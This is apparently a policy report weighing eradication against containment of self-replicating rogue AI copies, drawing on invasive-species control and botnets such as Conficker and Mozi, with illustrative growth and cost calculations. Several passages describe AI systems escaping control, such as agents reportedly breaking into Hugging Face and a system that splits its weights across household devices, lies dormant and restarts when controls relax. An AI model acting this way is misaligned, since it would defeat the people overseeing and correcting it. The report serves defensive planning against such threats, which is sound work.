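
Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, and the developer can't recall them, see where they run, or stop a copy by closing an account. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Responders would have to find and clean each machine or get its owner to do it, which was the least successful part of the Conficker campaign. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's warning that such copies would have no central switch-off point.

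Detection is also harder. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that people can use and modify open models with little oversight. They add that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and that the industry has no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

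How long a provider's ability to switch off its model remains useful depends on how far open models trail hosted ones. Palisade's results suggest a gap of a year or less for this task. The larger Qwen model scored 6 to 19 percent, at least matching Anthropic's best model from a year earlier. The smaller one scored 33 percent, clearly passing it, though having a smaller file to move may have helped. This was one test under artificial conditions, and open models may be further behind at earning money or avoiding detection.

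### Speed, detection and removal

Managers have decades of trap records for the spongy moth, but nobody has measured how fast copies of a replicating AI multiply outside a test, what share of those copies defenders would detect or how long removal would take.

Anthropic estimates that the number of infected devices would double every few days. One copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, close to the size of the hypothetical fleet. That would take 51 days at three days per doubling and 102 days at six. But the estimate is based on laboratory work, and failed break-ins would slow the spread. Growth would also slow as easy targets ran out, which eventually stopped Conficker.

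Copies would spread faster if they made better use of notes from earlier copies or ran on faster hardware. A population on stolen cloud accounts could grow much faster than one on TV boxes, so there may be no single doubling time to measure.

The share of copies that defenders detect depends on what they can observe. Conficker machines reported to addresses that defenders controlled, but an AI copy with its own weights wouldn't have to report to anyone. Even for Mozi, a botnet that experts know well, detection depended heavily on the monitoring system. Mohammed and colleagues queried the botnet itself and found 172,706 hosts that one of their monitoring systems had missed. A much larger set of monitored addresses detected all but 6,065 of those hosts.

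Mozi is easy to notice because infected devices constantly search the internet for others to infect. AI copies might behave the same way. Google says current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, but it expects them to become stealthier.

How quickly copies are removed matters as much as how quickly they spread. If copies double every three days when nobody interferes, their number falls only if the average copy survives for less than about 4.3 days. This limit is proportional to the doubling time, so it is about 8.7 days for copies that double every six days.

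The few recorded removal times come from other kinds of intrusion and vary widely. Victims of cloud theft may notice within days because of the bill. The agent in the telecommunications attack was active for more than two weeks, and researchers discovered it only because its operator had left a working directory open to the internet. Conficker infections took about 18 months to fall by half. Small models on household devices would probably persist more like Conficker than like cloud theft, since the owner of a TV box gets no bill for its computing and may never learn that it is infected.

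## When to switch from eliminating replicating AI to containing it

Nobody appears to have published a spread rate or a cost at which responders should stop trying to eradicate replicating AI and contain it instead. The published thresholds mark the point at which an outbreak sustains itself. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an attack that passes from one AI agent to the next. If owners clean 5 percent of the infected agents in each cycle of interaction, one infected agent infects 21 to 32 others. The outbreak dies out only when that number is below one. By the same formula, the number stays above one even if owners clean half of the infected agents in each cycle. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff, similar to the Allee effect in insects.

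A planner could use such thresholds to judge whether copies will multiply, but not to decide when to switch from elimination to containment. The two tests below are calculations original to this report and use invented inputs, so they can show which quantities matter most but not where the real threshold lies.

### Can responders remove copies faster than they multiply?

A population that doubles every *T* days grows at a rate of ln 2/*T* a day, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Its numbers fall only if responders remove copies faster than that:

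daily removal rate > ln 2/*T*

Suppose responders can find 60 percent of the copies, and a findable copy lasts 20 days on average before they remove it. Each day they remove a twentieth of the findable copies, or 3 percent of the whole population. The population shrinks only if its doubling time without removal is longer than about 23 days.

| Doubling time without removal | Growth per day | What happens to 10,000 copies |
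|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 1.7% | Cleared in about 2 years |
| 30 days | 2.3% | Cleared in about 3.7 years |
| 20 days | 3.5% | Double in about 5 months |
| 3 days | 23% | Double in about 3½ days |

("Cleared" means that the expected number has fallen to one.)

Near the threshold, removing copies a little faster saves a lot of time. If copies double every 30 days, cutting the mean removal time from 20 days to 15 shortens elimination from 3.7 years to 1.5.

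The real figures could be much less favourable. Anthropic expects infected devices to double every few days. At three days per doubling, responders who can find 60 percent of the copies would have to remove each of those within about two and a half days. Companies have been slower even with models they were testing themselves. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in the incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

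### Copies that stay hidden

The 3 percent figure is an average across findable copies, which responders remove at 5 percent a day, and hidden copies, which they never remove. With a 30-day doubling time, the average passes the spread test, but the hidden copies can still make eradication impossible.

Suppose 4,000 of the original 10,000 copies are hidden, 40 percent of new copies are hidden regardless of which kind of copy made them, and hidden copies multiply as fast as findable ones. The total falls for about two weeks, to roughly 9,600, because responders are removing findable copies faster than new copies appear. Then it rises, and after a year there are about 490,000 copies, of which responders can find only 22 percent.

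Planners should therefore look at the average lifetime of a copy. For elimination to work, it has to stay below 1.44 times the doubling time, or about 43 days here. Since the findable copies last 20 days, the hidden ones must last less than 78 days on average. Responders can still succeed if they take two months to find a hidden copy, but not if they never find the 40 percent of copies that are hidden.

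*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar method to rogue behaviour that spreads between AI agents without changing their weights. It gives each type of agent session its own rates of spread and recovery and concludes that the threshold has to be estimated for each deployment. For replicating AI, the removal rate for copies nobody has found yet would be the hardest to estimate.

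Some hidden copies might lie dormant. Responders could then remove every active copy, see no activity for months and wrongly conclude that they had eliminated the AI.

### What is eradication worth?

Even if eradication is possible, it may cost more than it is worth. The formula for insects compares the cost of clearing infested land with the cost of managing a front, but replicating AI occupies no land. A planner can use yearly costs instead:

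- *H* is the yearly cost of containment.
- *R* is the yearly residual damage that contained copies still do.
- *W* is the yearly cost of watching for new copies after eradication and clearing them.
- *p* is the chance that eradication succeeds.
- *a* is the discount rate.

Containment costs *H* + *R* every year. If eradication succeeds, the yearly cost drops to *W*. If it fails, the planner falls back on containment and has lost only the money spent on the attempt. Eradication is therefore worth attempting if its one-off cost is less than:

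*p*(*H* + *R* − *W*)/*a*

Suppose containment costs $200 million a year and leaves $300 million a year in damage, while monitoring after elimination costs $150 million a year. Successful elimination then saves $350 million a year. If the chance of success is 50 percent, the attempt is worth up to $4,375 million at a discount rate of 4 percent and up to $700 million at 25 percent.

A discount rate of 25 percent may suit a technology that changes this fast, though it would be far too high for a forest. It could represent an ordinary rate of 4 percent plus a 21 percent chance each year that a new outbreak too large to clear will undo the eradication. At that rate, a planner should pay for eradication only if it is cheap, because success probably won't last.

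The answer changes completely if contained copies could cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that they cause a loss of $10 trillion. That adds an average of $10 billion a year to *R*:

| Most that an attempt is worth | At 4 percent | At 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of success | $4.4 billion | $700 million |
| One chance in ten | $875 million | $140 million |
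| Even chance, with the risk of catastrophe | $129 billion | $20.7 billion |
| One chance in ten, with the risk of catastrophe | $25.9 billion | $4.1 billion |

The risk of catastrophe would reverse most decisions to contain. Without that risk, a $10 billion campaign with an even chance of success is a poor investment, even at a discount rate of 4 percent. It becomes worthwhile once the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss exceeds about 1 in 22,000. This makes the test very hard to use, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 22,000 from 1 in 200,000 for something that has never happened.

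The test should also count only the risk that eradication removes. If anyone could start another outbreak the following week, much of the same risk also belongs in *W* and cancels out. If good containment made a catastrophe ten times less likely, *R* would rise by $1 billion instead of $10 billion. A planner who fears a catastrophe should therefore spend more on responding, but not necessarily on eradication.

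### Containment without a map

Responders who fail the spread test can't contain the copies by removal alone, because the number of copies keeps growing, so they also have to limit what the copies can use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. For the small models likely to spread first, containment would probably mean limiting their access to computing power, accounts, payments and networks.

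Computing power is the nearest thing replicating AI has to an invasive species' territory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He wants governments to track AI chips, require hardware that reports where each chip is, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. He proposes this to let governments restrict the training of dangerous models, but the same records would also help to keep copies of a replicating AI out of data centres. These measures wouldn't keep copies off household devices, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

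Cloud companies and model providers could check who opens an account and cancel stolen logins. Banks and payment firms could freeze the money that copies use to rent computers. Internet providers could disconnect infected devices or watch for very large file transfers, since the weights of the biggest open models take up about a terabyte.

Managers would also need a measure of success, like the spongy moth programme's 10-moth line. The number of copies would be a poor measure, because a few hundred copies in a data centre could have more computing power than Anthropic's whole hypothetical fleet of household devices. Containment could instead mean keeping every copy off data-centre hardware. It would then fail once copies established themselves there, even if the total number was falling. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports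 Anthropic's suggestion that small models might find ways into data centres, so managers would have to defend this boundary actively.

Containment can also make eradication feasible again. Suppose copies double every 20 days and find new hosts by trying devices at random. If manufacturers fix half of the vulnerable devices, attempts succeed half as often and the doubling time rises to 40 days. If no copies are hidden, removing 3 percent a day would then eliminate 10,000 copies in about two years. Without the fix, their number would keep growing at the same removal rate.

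### Where the comparison with insects breaks down

Slow the Spread depends on a population front that staff can locate every year. Replicating AI could copy itself to the far side of the world as easily as to a nearby computer, so every copy would be an isolated colony and there would be no continuous front.

Managers of replicating AI could defend boundaries between kinds of machines, such as household devices and data centres, instead of boundaries between places. The varroa mite, which travels between regions overnight on trucks, may be a better comparison than the spongy moth. Sharov and Liebhold's method for choosing how fast an invasion front should move has no obvious use here, but the cost test still applies because it does not depend on geography.

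Partial control may also select for copies that can survive it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that inherited changes can produce a variant that leaves more than one successor on average, even when the original leaves fewer than one. In the example with a 30-day doubling time, responders would reduce 10,000 ordinary copies to about 640 in 13 months. If one copy had become impossible to find at the start and passed on that trait, it would have about 10,000 descendants by then.

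Insects adapt to insecticides as well, though more slowly. A failed eradication campaign can also select for copies that are hard to find, so adaptation doesn't clearly favour eradication over containment. It is a reason to act fast, while there are few copies and little variation among them, and to use controls that a clever copy can't learn to avoid. Gruetzemacher recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits, such as power-plant shutdown switches that software can't override. These switches could stop even copies that evade antivirus software, because those copies still need electricity.

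Deliberate evasion is a harder problem. USDA can reasonably declare an area clear after finding no longhorned beetles for four years, because beetles don't stop breeding until inspections end, but an AI might stop replicating and wait. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles and restarts the system.

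Hiding would also limit what such a system could do. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model across scattered devices might take excessive computing power and cause long delays, and a dormant copy does no damage and makes no further copies. Evasion therefore weakens the case for eradication more than the case for containment, because responders can limit copies they haven't found but can't be sure they have removed every copy. However, if copies can lie dormant, a quiet period isn't good evidence that either strategy is working.

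If the model is public, someone can release it again. *Evolutionary AI Control* examines a similar case, in which a permitted source keeps producing copies that couldn't sustain a population on their own. In the 30-day example without hidden copies, the population shrinks by about 0.7 percent a day. If somebody starts one new copy every day, the total settles at about 145 instead of zero, and with ten a day it settles at about 1,450.

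Insects also keep arriving at ports, and governments still eradicate new colonies. A planner can include the cost of this work in *W*, and eradication remains worthwhile as long as new outbreaks are small and cheap to clear. But fire ants arrive by accident, whereas a person could deliberately release a model in a thousand places on the same day. Port inspection also has no close equivalent for a model whose weights anyone can download at home.

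The most drastic responses would cause enormous collateral harm. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone if an AI that threatened human survival had spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough pulse. Buildings might still protect many computers, other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack, and the pulse could destroy the power supply people need.

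Another option is to shut down the internet. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them in the United States. If they all stopped working, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling groups of undersea cables and the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, would disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer concludes that shutting down the internet's routing system "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI".

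If a shutdown stopped a tenth of the world's economic output, it would cost roughly $30 billion a day. The $4.4 billion that eradication is worth in the first example would pay for about three and a half hours of shutdown, and the $129 billion in the example with a risk of catastrophe would pay for about four days.

Like mirex, these measures would harm much besides their target, but responders also have narrower ones, such as cutting power to a single data centre. Collateral harm doesn't always favour containment over eradication, because a shutdown is itself a form of containment, and the harm it does keeps growing until responders have another way to deal with the copies.

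### Contain first, then eradicate

American governments first tried to eradicate the spongy moth and the ash borer, and turned to containment when that failed. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, reverses the order. Responders first contain an AI by cutting off the infrastructure it needs, and they may leave it alive in that state. They must then "neutralise" it, which means eliminating the threat, before lifting the restrictions. Otherwise, he argues, the AI would become about as dangerous as before.

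This order makes sense for something that multiplies quickly. A caterpillar outbreak hardly changes during a month of planning, but AI copies that doubled every three days would increase about a thousandfold in that time. The order also resembles Queensland's current fire ant plan, in which containment is a stage of eradication.

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

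- Class 0 stays within a single facility. Examples are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- Class 2 shuts down essential services such as power across wide areas, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

If an AI is deliberately resisting control, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have checked that it worked. If AI systems are out of control but not deliberately resisting it, he prefers automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

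Replicating AI appears in the framework as a "swarm" of agents spread across cloud services and household devices. Each agent is only modestly capable, but the swarm is hard to eradicate. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it exposes a weakness in Class 1, because shutting down a cloud region does not stop copies on household devices.

He suggests that officials move to a higher class when damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the response would cause. He gives no figures, and when damage grows quickly, the rule makes officials act too late. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every three days, and a shutdown would cost $100 billion. Officials following the rule would wait about 20 days, by which time there might be a hundred times as many copies to deal with. They should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent, not with the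 damage already done.

Gruetzemacher doesn't rule out permanent containment. He calls leaving restrictions such as network disconnections in place indefinitely a "surefire" but extremely costly way to neutralise an AI, and thinks governments are unlikely to do it unless the incident has already been close to an existential disaster. If the restrictions were only identity checks on cloud customers and limits on infected devices, governments might well keep them for decades, as they have kept the fire ant quarantine.

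His framework leaves out detection, which Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, treat as a problem of indications and warning. Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend that governments and developers agree on how to recognise a loss of control, that developers practise their escalation procedures regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an advanced system. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that mistook replicating AI for a foreign attack might retaliate against another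 country instead of asking for its help.

The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have also set out ten practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI, according to the Russian news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). After an incident, these organisations should isolate the affected systems, cancel logins, rebuild what the AI compromised and find the root cause. The guidance is a checklist of existing methods. It would help a company clean up its own network, but copies on other people's devices would need a different plan.

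### Should containment ever be the final aim?

The case for never accepting containment is that replicating AI might improve while contained, whereas an established moth population will still eat leaves in twenty years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that hides, resists shutdown and keeps getting more capable until humans pass a "point of no return". Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise such points beforehand, so waiting for a clear warning could mean acting too late.

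Limits on computing power might also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Those estimates mainly concern training, but if the computing power needed to run a capable model also falls, a cap that is safe this year may be too high next year.

However, Barnett's arguments also count against eradication. He writes that nobody has solved how to verify that every copy of a model is gone, so a government could never confirm that it had succeeded. He recommends not training catastrophically dangerous models in the first place. He also accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. If governments always refused to accept containment for those systems, they could end up in an endless campaign against a nuisance. According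 to Geo News, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected the idea that running a small model on cheap TV devices amounts to a security crisis.

The case for planning containment in advance is stronger, because even a government determined to eradicate every copy needs a fallback in case it fails. Suppose uncontrolled copies would do $2 billion of damage a year and a failed eradication attempt would leave no containment in place. With the other figures from the first example, eradication would need at least an 81 percent chance of success to be better than containment, even if the attempt cost nothing.

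Preparation also makes better responses possible. Vermeer finds that drastic action by one country on short notice is risky and unlikely to be enough, but that governments that have planned together could use local and national measures instead. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know food, medicine and power supplies can survive it. The online post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences that stop an AI from doing harm would work no matter who released it, including if it were an open model.

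Officials with a ready-made containment plan may switch to it too soon, especially when eradication is expensive and the copies seem quiet. They can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what would justify the switch, more precisely than Australia did for fire ants. One measure could be the average lifetime of a copy, allowing for copies found late. If responders can't bring it below 1.44 doubling times for less than the cost test allows, they should stop trying to eradicate the copies. Another measure could be the amount of data-centre computing power that copies control. If that keeps rising after the switch, containment is failing too, and officials have to decide whether to start shutting down cloud regions.
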